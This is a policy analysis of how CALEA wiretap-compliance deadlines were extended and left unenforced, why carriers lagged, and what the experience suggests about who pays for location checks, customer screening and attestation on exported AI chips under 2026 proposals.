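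The FCC called June 30, 2000 "a firm deadline". The FBI had asked it to rule out further extensions and to set interim milestones for carriers. The FCC left milestones to a later proceeding and said it could not limit carriers to one extension, because CALEA lets them petition for one or more. Commissioner Harold Furchtgott-Roth, who would have preferred a full two-year extension, doubted that the agency could "predict with such great precision when compliance will be possible".

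The FCC also maintained that its order would not delay compliance, since the equipment would be unavailable in October 1998 whatever it decided. It was right about the equipment, but a later deadline can reduce the pressure on manufacturers and carriers, and without milestones the FCC had no formal way to check their progress before 2000.

### Filing was enough

In April 2000, two months before the firm deadline, the FCC issued instructions for carriers seeking an extension. *CALEA Section 103 Compliance and Section 107(c) Petitions* (2000) explained that compliant equipment was less widely available than the industry had expected in 1998. It included a sample petition and encouraged carriers to file jointly. The FCC later refused to allow joint petitions under section 109(b).

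A carrier could support its petition with a letter from the FBI either approving its schedule for installing the software or acknowledging receiving it. It could also submit letters in which its switch manufacturers said they could not deliver by June 30, 2000, and gave the dates they had agreed to instead. A carrier that filed either kind of letter by May 31, 2000, could get a temporary extension of up to nine months before the FCC ruled on its petition. Carriers with neither had to justify even a temporary extension.

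The FCC also read section 107(c) generously. Besides whether the technology was available, it would consider whether the carrier was about to upgrade its network for other reasons, because Congress had expected carriers to introduce new technology in the normal course of business. A carrier could therefore have a case for more time even if it could already buy the software.

The FCC hoped to decide every petition by March 31, 2001. It had already let temporary extensions run to June 30, and the FCC's *Common Carrier Bureau Extends Preliminary Extension Date for CALEA Section 103 Compliance* (2001) then gave wireline carriers until September 30. The bureau blamed the delay on the number of petitions, the duty to consult the Attorney General and the time each petition took to consider. A further order, *The Communications Assistance For Law Enforcement Act (CALEA)*, gave some carriers until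 December 21. *The Communications Assistance For Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), Section 107(c) Extension* decided other carriers' petitions and gave them until the dates in their letters from the FBI.

In September 2001 the FCC simplified the procedure further. A carrier that filed a complete petition automatically received an extension for the period it requested, up to two years, according to the rules quoted in the Justice Department Inspector General's 2004 audit. The extension lasted until that period ended or the FCC ruled on the petition. A carrier could petition again when its extension ran out, and the Act set no limit on how many times. A carrier that petitioned in 2000, 2002 and 2004 could extend its deadline by six years, longer than the original compliance period, if the FCC never rejected a petition.

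The wireless industry's association asked the FCC for a blanket extension of the September 30, 2001, deadline for packet-mode compliance. The FCC (2001) refused because only a small percentage of carriers used packet-mode technology and because the requirement was unrelated to the unresolved punch list. But with the deadline less than two weeks away, it gave carriers until November 19 to comply or petition individually.

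In 1998 the FCC justified a general extension by predicting that it would otherwise receive a large number of repetitive petitions. It later received more than 1,000 petitions, and each complete one brought an extension of up to two years. When the two years ended, the FCC had not ruled on the petitions, according to its *The Wireline Competition and Wireless Telecommunications Bureaus Announce a Revised Schedule* (2003). The FBI had said it could not tell from the carriers' forms which carriers planned to have packet-mode wiretaps working on time. The FCC added ten weeks, to January 30, 2004, and warned that it would not routinely grant more blanket extensions. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2009 that the FCC had taken no further action on that extension.

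In August 2000, the D.C. Circuit sent four of the six punch-list features back to the FCC. Most carriers and police agencies agreed that it made little sense to install the other two first, so the FCC suspended the deadline for those two. It said it would set a deadline for all the required features that was no later than June 30, 2002. It kept that date when it restored the four features on April 11, 2002, which left carriers 80 days, compared with the six months it had allowed in 1998 for buying, testing and installing equipment. Carriers that petitioned for an extension had until June 30, 2004.

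On its June 2004 web page *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA)*, the FCC described solutions for conventional telephone calls as "now widely available" and told all carriers to have the punch list working by June 30. It also explained how to apply for more time.

SBC's 2002 petition shows how a carrier could argue for another extension even if the technology was widely available, which should have made the test hard for most carriers to meet. SBC had spent over a year trying to make Siemens' wiretap software work in its network. It expected the FBI to say there was no technical reason to reject the software, and understood that the FBI had tested it with a small rural carrier. SBC argued that its own network was vastly different in size and design, and that CALEA prohibited the FBI from dictating that design. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reproduced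 the argument but did not say who was right. SBC had identified a real ambiguity, because software can be on the market without being ready for a particular network. The FCC had hundreds of petitions to consider and was poorly placed to judge each network.

### The FBI's flexible deployment program

The letters that supported most petitions came from the FBI's flexible deployment program, which began in January 2000. A carrier gave the FBI a schedule for every switch in its network, along with information about recent wiretaps. The FBI ranked the switches by how often police had used them. If the schedule did not delay the high-priority switches, the FBI supported the carrier's petition, and the carrier could install the wiretap software during its ordinary upgrades. The FCC encouraged carriers to join because a letter from the FBI also satisfied the FCC's duty to consult the Attorney General.

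The FBI ran four rounds. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General published the FBI's figures for each:

| Round | Open to carriers | Technology | Extension sought until | Carriers filing | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | January–June 2000 | Wireline and wireless | June 30, 2002 | 1,400 | 10,784 |
| Second | August–November 2001 | Packet-mode | November 19, 2003 | – | – |
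| Third | May–June 2002 | Wireline and wireless | June 30, 2004 | 607 | 7,317 |
| Fourth | May–June 2004 | Wireline and wireless | June 30, 2006 | 400 | 1,287 |

The FBI canceled the packet-mode round because too few technical standards existed, and it gave no totals for the round. The FCC found that about 98 percent of the wireline companies asking for packet-mode extensions had enrolled in the program by then.

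In the other rounds, the number of switches covered by petitions fell by 88 percent between 2000 and 2004. The average petition covered about eight switches in the first round, 12 in the third and three in the fourth, so the last carriers to file were mostly small or had only a few switches left. The decline probably reflects real progress, but a carrier that stopped filing did not have to show that its wiretaps worked.

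The program was a sensible way to ration scarce installation work. Carriers could delay work on switches in counties where police had never ordered a wiretap, with little risk to public safety, and they saved money by avoiding special upgrades. The program also gave the FBI schedules that it could not otherwise demand. Its weakness was that a carrier could ask for another two years when its schedule ran out.

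The FBI eventually turned against the extensions it had supported, arguing in comments to the FCC in November 2004 that carriers' use of section 107(c) petitions had undermined compliance (FBI 2004). An industry representative told the Inspector General's auditors that the FBI itself had proposed flexible deployment, and that a strategy with hundreds of extensions had been "good enough at the time". Both had a point, since the FBI's letters made extensions easier to get, but after September 2001 a carrier could get one just by filing, and the FBI at least obtained a schedule in return for its support.

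The FBI's main attempt to withhold support for extensions came on April 28, 2003, when it told Verizon, BellSouth and SBC that it would not back their petitions for extensions to June 2004. It said the carriers had refused to accommodate high-priority police needs. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General asked for evidence. The FBI pointed to the minutes of a forum where federal, state and local police discussed technical problems, but the auditors found no significant references in them to problems caused by carriers' delays. FBI staff then said that police had made such comments at the meetings but that these were evidently missing from the minutes.

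There is too little evidence to tell whether the three companies had been uncooperative, but the refusal seems to have changed little. Under the April 2000 rules, a temporary extension ended 45 days after the FBI rejected a carrier's schedule, unless the carrier produced other evidence. Under the September 2001 rules, as the FCC later described them, the extension lasted until the FCC ruled. FBI officials told the auditors that the FCC had not ruled on the three petitions, so the companies kept their extra time.

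### Why nobody enforced the deadlines

Under CALEA, the court that had approved a wiretap could issue an enforcement order if the carrier failed to carry out the wiretap, or the Attorney General could seek one in a civil case. A carrier faced a fine of up to $10,000 a day only if it then violated the order.

The fine therefore punished a company for disobeying a court, not for the years of delay before the case. The maximum was $3.65 million a year. At that rate, the fines would have taken almost five years to reach the $17.9 million that one wireline carrier reported spending on its switches, although few companies would defy a court for so long. In its April 2000 notice, the FCC also reminded carriers that crime victims might sue them if a working wiretap could have prevented the crime.

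As of March 2006, the FBI had not sought any enforcement orders. Its officials told the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General that this was because exemptions and extensions meant carriers did not currently have to comply with the law. The extensions therefore postponed compliance and also left courts with no violation to punish.

One industry representative instead argued that, because the government had "never once used the enforcement powers that CALEA gives them", the Justice Department must never have found a carrier that it could prove was breaking the law and depriving it of important evidence. The representative also disputed that extensions prevented enforcement, since the FCC had not ruled on the latest petitions. The FBI had the stronger case on that point, because the FCC wrote in May 2006 that it would continue, "as in the past", to treat a carrier as having a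 provisional two-year extension once it filed a petition.

But the FBI's explanation did not cover carriers that had newer equipment and neither complied nor petitioned, which had no protection after June 2000. The FBI assumed that a carrier without a petition must be compliant, while FCC officials told the auditors that some might be betting that police would never ask them for a wiretap. CALEA did not require carriers to prove compliance, so the government would first have had to find such a carrier.

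Suing a carrier was little use to police who needed a wiretap immediately. A local official said that a judge would be willing to order the carrier to explain itself, but that the hearing would take three months to arrange. Investigators would often use a traditional wiretap instead.

The FBI wanted the FCC to enforce CALEA. The FCC already penalized carriers over other technical mandates, such as letting customers keep their numbers when they changed companies and giving emergency services a caller's location. If the FCC could also fine carriers for lacking wiretap capability, it would not have to wait for a wiretap to fail.

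### One date for internet providers

The FCC was much stricter with the broadband and internet telephone providers it brought under CALEA in 2005. In August 2004, it had already proposed restricting section 107(c) extensions, in a notice that the Federal Register (2004) published the next month. Its 2005 order gave the newly covered companies 18 months from the order's effective date to comply, and its May 2006 order confirmed that the deadline for all of them was May 14, 2007.

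The United States Telecom Association had asked for the 18 months to start when the 2006 order took effect, which would have moved the deadline to February 2008. The request was reasonable in one respect, because the companies did not know until the 2006 order what relief they could get or how the FCC would enforce the rules. They had, however, known since 2005 that CALEA covered them.

The FCC kept the date and refused to set a later one for small companies or to make the deadline depend on finished technical standards. It reasoned that a single date would give manufacturers, carriers and police a common goal, and that different dates would give some companies a competitive advantage and encourage criminals to move to the networks with the most time left. It also expected small companies to benefit, because an early deadline for everyone would push manufacturers to develop products that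 small companies could buy.

This reversed the FCC's approach in 1998, when it had set the deadline by counting forward from the publication of a standard. The FCC could take the risk partly because the technology for compliance was further along. Standards for internet telephone service were finished or nearly finished. Newer types of broadband still lacked standards, but the FCC noted that some providers could place probes in their networks to copy a target's traffic, that some solutions needed only new software, and that companies could hire outside vendors.

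Each provider also had to file a progress report stating whether its service already complied, whether it would use an industry standard or its own solution, what problems it was having with manufacturers or installation, and when it expected to finish. The FCC shared the reports with the FBI but kept them from the public. The FCC needed the reports because it had previously learned about delays from extension petitions and flexible deployment schedules, which few providers would now file. It declined to adopt the fixed compliance benchmarks that police agencies had proposed for packet-mode services.

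The FCC's biggest change was to end section 107(c) extensions for equipment deployed on or after October 25, 1998. It would dismiss a pending petition unless the carrier certified that all the equipment in the petition had been deployed before that date. Carriers with older equipment could still petition, but joining the FBI's program was no longer enough. They had to submit a plan with dates and describe their efforts to comply since the earlier deadlines.

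The Act had always limited section 107(c) extensions to equipment installed before the 1998 cutoff, and the FCC had quoted that limit in the 1998 order. But as late as June 2004, the FCC was still telling every carrier on its web page to comply or obtain an extension for equipment installed after January 1, 1995, without mentioning the cutoff. If the FCC had applied the limit from the start, a carrier that installed a switch in 1999 could not have used section 107(c) to delay compliance. The FCC might have had trouble enforcing the limit while compliant equipment was scarce, but scarcity was a much weaker reason for not enforcing it by 2004.

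Industry commenters argued that only the courts could enforce CALEA. The FCC held that its general authority to make rules implementing the Act gave it the power to impose fines. It concluded that it could also issue cease-and-desist orders and act against manufacturers and support companies. In June 2006 the D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's decision to apply CALEA to broadband and internet telephone providers.

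The number of providers that were ready on May 14, 2007 is harder to establish, because the progress reports were confidential and the Congressional Research Service's March 2009 review gives no count. The review also mentions no extension of the date. More than a year before the deadline, one internet telephone provider told the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General that it was developing a solution, and other carriers said that their internet telephone services could already deliver everything in the J-Standard and the punch list. The providers said they had never received a request to tap an internet call, so police had not yet used those systems.

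## How much of the network complied and what caused the delay

The FBI gave auditors an estimate of how many switches could carry out a CALEA wiretap, since no government agency ever counted them. After spending or committing about $450 million, the FBI believed the CALEA software was active on 10 to 20 percent of wireline switches, about 50 percent of wireless switches from before the 1995 cutoff and about 90 percent of newer wireless switches. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General published the same percentages in April 2004 and March 2006, so the published estimates showed no progress by carriers over those two years.

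### Two readings of the estimate

The 2004 audit is inconsistent about what these percentages measure. In its summary, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General applied them to all switches of each type. At one point in the detailed findings, it applied them only to "resident software", meaning switches on which carriers had already installed the software. By late 2003, carriers had installed it on 39 percent of older wireline switches, 51 percent of newer ones and 85 percent of both older and newer wireless switches.

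| Type of switch | Total | With software | Active, if the estimate covers all switches | Active, if it covers only those with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireline | 14,677 | 6,127 | 1,468–2,935 (10–20%) | 613–1,225 (4–8%) |
| Wireless, older | 317 | 270 | 159 (50%) | 135 (43%) |
| Wireless, newer | 1,799 | 1,530 | 1,619 (90%) | 1,377 (77%) |

For newer wireless switches, the narrower reading fits the FBI's data better, because 90 percent of the total would be about 90 more switches than the number that had the software. But some carriers may have used software that the FBI had not bought. The FBI also appears to have assumed the 85 percent figure for both age groups rather than counting switches.

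The broader reading is more likely for wireline. The auditors used it in their 2004 conclusion and again in 2006, when the FBI described a calculation that started from all wireline switches. The 4 to 8 percent figure probably comes from careless wording.

### Why nobody knew the true rate

In 2004, FBI officials based the estimate on their regular dealings with the industry. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General described the method they were using by 2006. They estimated the number of wireline switches from an industry directory and found that 80 to 85 percent were in the flexible deployment program, through which carriers got FBI support for extensions. The carriers that owned the rest had not asked for more time, so the FBI assumed that those switches complied.

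This was weak evidence. A carrier with only exempt switches needed no extension and could leave the software off. Carriers in the program had given the FBI schedules for activating their switches, and some had presumably kept to them.

The FBI also concluded from the same program that about 1,000 carriers must have finished, because about 1,400 had joined the first round and 400 the fourth. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with its estimate. The number of switches in the program fell by about 9,500 between those rounds. If all of those had become compliant, they would have made up more than half of the switches in the FBI's 2003 figures. The auditors also pointed out that the 400 carriers were not necessarily among the original 1,400.

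The FCC had no better figure. States license telephone companies, and their records were not always current. The FCC did not know how many carriers existed, and CALEA did not require carriers to report their compliance to anyone.

In 2004 auditors at the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General recommended that the FBI collect the data. In its reply, published with the audit, the FBI said it expected to get the data from carriers it reimbursed and from compliance benchmarks it had asked the FCC to impose. The FBI later reimbursed only two large carriers for activation, and the FCC declined to adopt the benchmarks.

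The FBI therefore sent carriers a voluntary survey in late 2005. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's 2008 audit, 258 carriers replied, with these results for 3,858 switches:

| Status | Switches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software not installed | 169 | 4% |
| Software installed but not active | 151 | 4% |
| Software active, but staff not trained to use it or otherwise make it available | 1,210 | 31% |
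| Able to deliver a CALEA wiretap | 2,328 | 60% |

These carriers had active software on 92 percent of their switches, far more than the FBI's national estimate for wireline. They were probably not typical, because a carrier that had done nothing had little reason to answer the survey. Still, even if no other carrier had activated the software, it would have been active on 18 percent of the roughly 20,000 switches the FBI believed were in the country, and 12 percent could have delivered a wiretap.

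Activating the software also did not guarantee a working wiretap. Almost four fifths of the switches that could not deliver a wiretap had active software but no staff ready to use it. In other cases the software was faulty. From 2005 to 2007 FBI engineers tested wiretap products at 12 providers of newer services, and the auditors reviewed 50 of the defects the engineers found. Of these, 26 would have given police incomplete data. One product could not start a wiretap unless the target's modem and computer were already on.

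### What five carriers reported

For the 2006 audit, five wireline companies gave figures for their own networks:

| Carrier | Older switches | Compliant | Newer switches | Compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,900 | 0 (0%) | 300 | 300 (100%) |
| B | 634 | 634 (100%) | 113 | 113 (100%) |
| C | – | – | 270 | 270 (100%) |
| D | 1,311 | 989 (75%) | 380 | 380 (100%) |
| E | 290 | 1 (0.3%) | 222 | 222 (100%) |
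| **Total** | **4,135** | **1,624 (39%)** | **1,285** | **1,285 (100%)** |

Carrier C had inherited many of its switches from other companies and thought that some might be older than the cutoff.

The five companies together had 2,909 compliant switches, or 20 percent of all wireline switches in the FBI's 2003 figures. The national rate was therefore probably above the FBI's range by the time of the audit, unless these companies exaggerated or almost no other carrier had activated anything. The table gives little information about small carriers. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General lists Verizon, BellSouth, SBC, Qwest and Sprint among the companies it interviewed.

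At first sight, the payment rule made a large difference to compliance. All of the newer switches complied, but only 39 percent of the older ones did. Carriers had to pay for compliance on newer switches but could wait for the government to pay for older ones. The FBI's free licenses covered both groups, so the price of the software cannot explain the gap.

But other differences between the groups could explain the gap in compliance. Newer switches were generally easier to upgrade, since an old one might need other work before it could run the wiretap software. Incentives may also have affected what carriers reported. Reporting a gap in newer equipment might have meant admitting a violation, and a company that wanted money for its older switches had a reason to say it was waiting for payment. Carrier A also owned almost half of the older switches, and without it their compliance rate would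 be 73 percent.

The exemption allowed carriers to delay upgrading older switches, but Carrier B made all 634 of its older switches compliant, and Carrier D did the same for three quarters of a much larger group. Age therefore did not make compliance technically impossible, at least for the models these companies used.

The FBI's wireless estimates also suggest that the legal duty mattered. The software was present on the same share of older and newer switches, but carriers had activated it on about 50 percent of the older ones and 90 percent of the newer ones. These estimates are rough, and newer switches may have been easier to upgrade.

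### Who blamed whom

The FBI mainly blamed the carriers for the delay. It considered their cost estimates exorbitant, objected to their repeated extensions and complained that CALEA let the industry decide what police needed. The FBI had one vote in the groups that wrote the standards, and those groups rejected its contributions several times. In February 2003 it stopped participating actively in work on a wireless broadband standard. It wanted the industry to explain why a feature was not feasible, instead of police having to justify asking for it.

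Some carriers thought the FBI had been slow to define its requirements and had then asked for everything at once. One suggested the FBI get a basic standard approved and add features later. Carriers also complained about slow and faulty software from manufacturers, and several said they were waiting for the FBI to pay for activation on their older switches.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General changed its emphasis between 2004 and 2006. In 2004 it largely shared the FBI's view, listing the carriers' challenges to the standards and cost rules and their high estimates as the main reasons for delay. It also cited license negotiations that had begun in 1998 and were only then ending, and the FCC's extensions, though it noted that the FBI had not objected to the extensions until recently. In 2006 it called the litigation over standards the primary reason. The Congressional Research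 Service's *Digital Surveillance* (2004) also attributed the missed 1998 deadline to disagreements involving the industry.

### Which explanations fit

Compliance started late because work on standards was slow. The government published its detailed list of requirements in June 1996, 20 months after CALEA became law. GAO had found that spring that collecting public comments and changing the requirements were delaying the FBI. The industry then took another 18 months to publish the J-Standard, even though the FBI had circulated documents in 1994 and 1995 that already contained the disputed punch-list features.

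Software development added to the delay. One carrier put the normal development time at 18 to 24 months. According to the 2006 audit, every combination of carrier and manufacturer needed a different solution. In the spring of 2000, RCR Wireless reported that only Nortel had publicly announced compliant technology in its latest upgrades.

Development and installation alone would have made carriers miss the deadline. The FCC's 1998 timetable for the undisputed features allowed time for both but none for litigation, and it still ended 20 months after the deadline. Even so, the Department of Justice (2004) suggested that broadband and internet telephone providers could design, deploy and test their wiretap features within 12 months.

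The lawsuit over the punch list explains less of the delay than the auditors thought. Qwest told the FCC in 2002 that the undisputed core of the J-Standard already provided about 95 percent of the capabilities that CALEA required. Carriers could have activated that core while the courts considered the disputed capabilities. Many preferred to install everything together to save work, so the dispute probably did delay parts of the core. But the FCC settled the dispute in April 2002, and wireless companies had faced it too, so it cannot explain why so many wireline switches were still inactive in 2005.

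Late appropriations do not explain the delay well either, because the FBI had no software to buy while the fund was small. By late 2003 the FBI had money left but could not agree with the carriers on a price for activation.

Extensions gave carriers more time to make their newer switches comply, and carriers probably used it. But the five carriers reported that all of their newer switches complied. The switches that still did not comply were older ones, which were exempt and so did not need an extension.

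That leaves the carriers' wait for payment as the best explanation for the gap that remained in 2005. According to the Justice Department's Inspector General, the department argued that carriers should not use a lack of government money as an excuse, but CALEA allowed them that excuse for older switches. Some of the waiting may have been bargaining. SBC and Qwest never reached agreements for the FBI to pay for activation across their networks, yet the FBI later said that both had deployed CALEA software without reimbursement. The 2008 audit does not give the dates or the number of switches.

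The age of the equipment still explains only part of the difference between wireline and wireless. Based on the FBI's percentages for all switches, about 84 percent of wireless switches were active. If wireline companies had activated their older and newer switches at the same rates as wireless companies, their overall rate would have been 58 percent, because so many of their switches were old. The FBI estimated that the actual wireline rate was 10 to 20 percent. Even twice that rate would be below 58 percent, so something besides age held wireline back. Low demand is a likely reason, since police had less and less use for landline wiretaps.

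### What the delay cost investigations

The FBI could not show auditors how far the delay had hurt police work. The auditors looked for signs of harm in the federal courts' annual wiretap reports. Judges authorized 1,058 wiretaps in 1995 and 1,359 in 2002, and police installed between 90 and 97 percent of them each year, with no clear trend. The reports leave out national security wiretaps, pen registers, and wiretaps that police never requested because they knew the carrier could not help. Wiretapping did not collapse overall, but police could still have lost evidence in many individual cases.

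When the auditors asked for specific problems, the FBI gave them a document from October 2004 with 57 case examples. The auditors counted 27 successful wiretaps, 23 failures and eight general comments, which adds up to 58. The failures were:

- 16 on push-to-talk, a walkie-talkie service on mobile phones;
- three on internet telephone calls;
- two involving prepaid calling cards or cell phones;
- two in which the carrier delivered no audio.

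None of the examples described a problem with a wireline wiretap. This is fairly strong evidence that the inactive wireline switches did little damage, because the FBI was negotiating to pay for their activation at the time and would have benefited from a good example. It isn't conclusive, because police often used a traditional wiretap when a switch lacked the CALEA features, and they might not have reported that as a failure even if they missed something.

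An FBI survey of 120 officers in 2003 and 2004 hints at such losses. Twenty-five of them believed that criminals used telephone company features such as call forwarding and three-way calling to avoid surveillance. The survey did not establish whether the carrier lacked the software or the police agency could not afford to receive the data.

Where the software was inactive, wiretaps also took longer to set up. A New York official said that carriers with the software could also run more wiretaps at once. Agencies that still relied on landline wiretaps lost the most from the delay. One California official estimated that 99 percent of the agency's wiretaps were on wireless phones, while an official at another agency estimated about 70 percent. The auditors attributed the difference to the agencies' cases, because homicide investigators tap landlines more often than drug investigators do.

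The failures the FBI could document mostly involved new services. Some wireless carriers acknowledged that they had launched push-to-talk without a way to tap it and so could not carry out some surveillance. By the 2006 audit, the carriers in the FBI's examples had either deployed a solution or hired an outside company to provide one.

### Paying for wireline as wiretaps moved to mobile phones

Much of the money went to landline networks, which criminal investigators seldom tapped. In 2004, 88 percent of the wiretaps in the courts' report were on portable devices such as cell phones and pagers, while 5 percent were for homes and 2 percent for businesses. But 77 percent of the switches that had the FBI-funded software in late 2003 were landline, as were all the switches that the FBI later paid Verizon and BellSouth to activate. Switch counts are only a rough guide to spending, because the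 FBI had valued a cellular license more highly than a landline one.

Because of this mismatch, the auditors advised the FBI to reconsider spending the last $45 million on wireline switches. They suggested that the FBI first check whether local police could afford to receive the intercepted calls and whether the carrier was about to replace the equipment. They also cited a forecast that the number of residential internet telephone customers would grow from 3 million in 2005 to 27 million by the end of 2009.

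The FBI agreed to reexamine the plan but defended it in a reply published with the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's audit. It argued that activation would make the most of the licenses it had already bought, and that software for delivering calls over ordinary telephone lines would reduce costs for police. It also repeated its forecast that deals with all four large regional carriers would bring about 90 percent of wireline switches into compliance. That seems optimistic, because the four carriers supported "over 50 percent" of wireline switches, according to the FBI's documents. If only 10 to 20 percent of switches already complied, the carriers would have needed to support at least 70 percent of all switches to reach 90 percent compliance.

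Activating a switch made sense only if its expected use was worth the roughly $2,500 cost, regardless of how much had already been spent on licenses. If courts authorized 1,400 wiretaps a year, about as many as in 2002, and 12 percent were not on portable devices, there would be 168 such wiretaps, or one a year for every 87 wireline switches. Activating 87 switches would cost about $218,000. The cost per use would be lower in areas with many wiretaps, and lower still if police also used the switches for pen registers and national security cases. The FBI therefore had a good case for activating the switches police would use most, but a poor one for activating nearly all of them.

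It also had less freedom to redirect the money than the auditors' advice implied. It could reimburse carriers for newer equipment only after an FCC finding under section 109(b), and the FCC had never made one. About 97 percent of the older switches that remained eligible were wireline.

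## Who could pay for oversight capabilities in cloud and data-center infrastructure

Congress created a fund to reimburse carriers because CALEA changed the rules for equipment they had already bought. The leading American measures on AI computing mostly set conditions that a company must meet, at its own expense, before it can export or rent out advanced chips. This costs taxpayers less but makes the full cost harder to see.

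### What the money would pay for

Four kinds of oversight capability come up most often:

- A chip location check gives evidence that an exported chip is still where it is allowed to be.
- A customer identity check requires a compute provider to establish who is renting its machines and who owns that customer.
- A training-run report tells the government when a customer uses more than a set amount of computing to train an AI model.
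- Hardware-backed proof, which engineers call remote attestation, uses a secret key inside a chip to sign a record of the software that a machine is running.

Each has up to four types of cost:

| Capability | One-time design | Retrofit of existing machines | Running cost | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Software and a network of trusted servers, or an inspection program | A software update, if the chip has suitable security features | Operating the servers, or repeating the inspections | Investigating a chip that fails a check |
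| Customer identity check | Screening systems and procedures | Checking customers who have already signed up | Staff, ownership databases and repeat checks | Answering an agency's questions about a customer |
| Training-run report | A way to measure each customer's use | Little, if the provider already meters use for billing | Preparing reports | Answering follow-up questions |
| Hardware-backed proof | Security features in the chip and software to verify them | A software update, or a new chip if the old one lacks the features | Managing keys and lists of approved software | Verifying a particular job |

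The location check is the furthest along. In its most technical form, a trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. A precise check therefore needs servers fairly close to the data center, and someone has to pay for them and keep them secure.

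Design costs should matter much less for chips than they did for telephone switches. The FBI paid about $447 million for wiretap software, or roughly $27,000 for each of the 16,793 switches in its figures. The same sum spread over five million chips would be about $90 each, while an advanced AI chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Running costs can't be spread out in the same way, because an inspector has to visit each site and a provider has to check each customer.

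### What the published estimates leave out

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 through 2031. The bill would require exporters to use audits, attestations, location tracking or similar methods to show that advanced AI chips have not gone to countries such as China. The money would pay for the equivalent of ten more employees, averaging $240,000 a year each, at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

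The $12 million does not include what exporters would spend on the checks, which the Congressional Budget Office did not estimate. Exporters of these chips already need a license, and under the federal law on unfunded mandates, a new condition on a license is not a mandate. The office did treat as a mandate the bill's requirement that companies without a license supply information on request, and it expected this to cost them less than the law's threshold of $214 million a year.

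In 1994 the same office expected the government to spend $500 million on CALEA within three years, because that law put the retrofits in the federal budget. The much smaller estimate for the Chip Security Act therefore depends more on who would pay than on how much work there would be.

Chipmakers have argued about feasibility more than price. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster acknowledged they had put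 nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the location and identity of Nvidia products. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 data-center chips. So a usable location check exists, and a retrofit doesn't have to involve new hardware.

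Although the software is free to customers, Nvidia has paid to develop it and pays to run the service, and customers have to install it and deal with any alarms. Carriers also got their CALEA software free, and many left it turned off on their older landline switches. Nvidia has more leverage than the FBI had, because its customers want to buy more chips.

### What the current measures say about cost

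The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and in June Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding a version of it to the annual defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). *Tech: Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report on Senator Jim Banks's website, said in July that the Senate's defense bill would also include it. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval had been the last one needed. Congress had not yet released the final text.

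Huizenga's version mentions cost repeatedly but provides no money for companies. These are the main provisions:

- The Secretary of Commerce must analyze the cost of possible security mechanisms and recommend a set that is feasible and cost-effective.
- The Secretary must also develop incentives for the industry to adopt them. The text does not say what the incentives should be.
- The Secretary cannot use the bill to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, or features such as a "kill switch" that could hinder how a chip works.
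- Companies that only manufacture chips to someone else's design have no duties under the security requirements.
- The requirements do not apply to chips in the United States.

The Secretary would analyze the costs after the bill became law, so Congress would create the duty before knowing how much it would cost, as it did with CALEA. The bill reduces that risk by tying the first requirements to the Secretary's recommendations and to techniques already feasible at enactment. By contrast, carriers under CALEA had to meet functional requirements before anyone had agreed on a technical standard.

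The bill's first requirements apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. On a plain reading, a chip already in a Malaysian data center does not need a retrofit if it stays there, although the Secretary could still verify its location and demand information about it. Unlike CALEA, the bill does not promise to pay for older equipment, so owners have no reason to wait for a payment.

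Exporters' costs would depend heavily on which mechanism the Secretary chose. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March text made on-site audits one of several options and called only for "periodic" ones. Rehman wants random or short-notice inspections because a company that knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment. Such inspections would probably cost more, since inspectors could not plan efficient routes around a region, so an exporter allowed to choose the cheapest acceptable option would have little reason to choose them.

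The law already requires customer checks in some cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they may not import. It requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including the customers' indirect owners. It also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with an American parent are exempt from that license if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

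According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, the customer rule requires a license for chips going to a data center that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to certain companies. These are companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is based there. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip introduced in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

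That is small enough to affect a modest cloud company. A provider with 2,000 H100s would need to know how many it rents to customers with a Chinese parent company, and it may need to count its sites together if they work as one system. The rule also covers changes after the chips arrive, so the provider cannot check only once.

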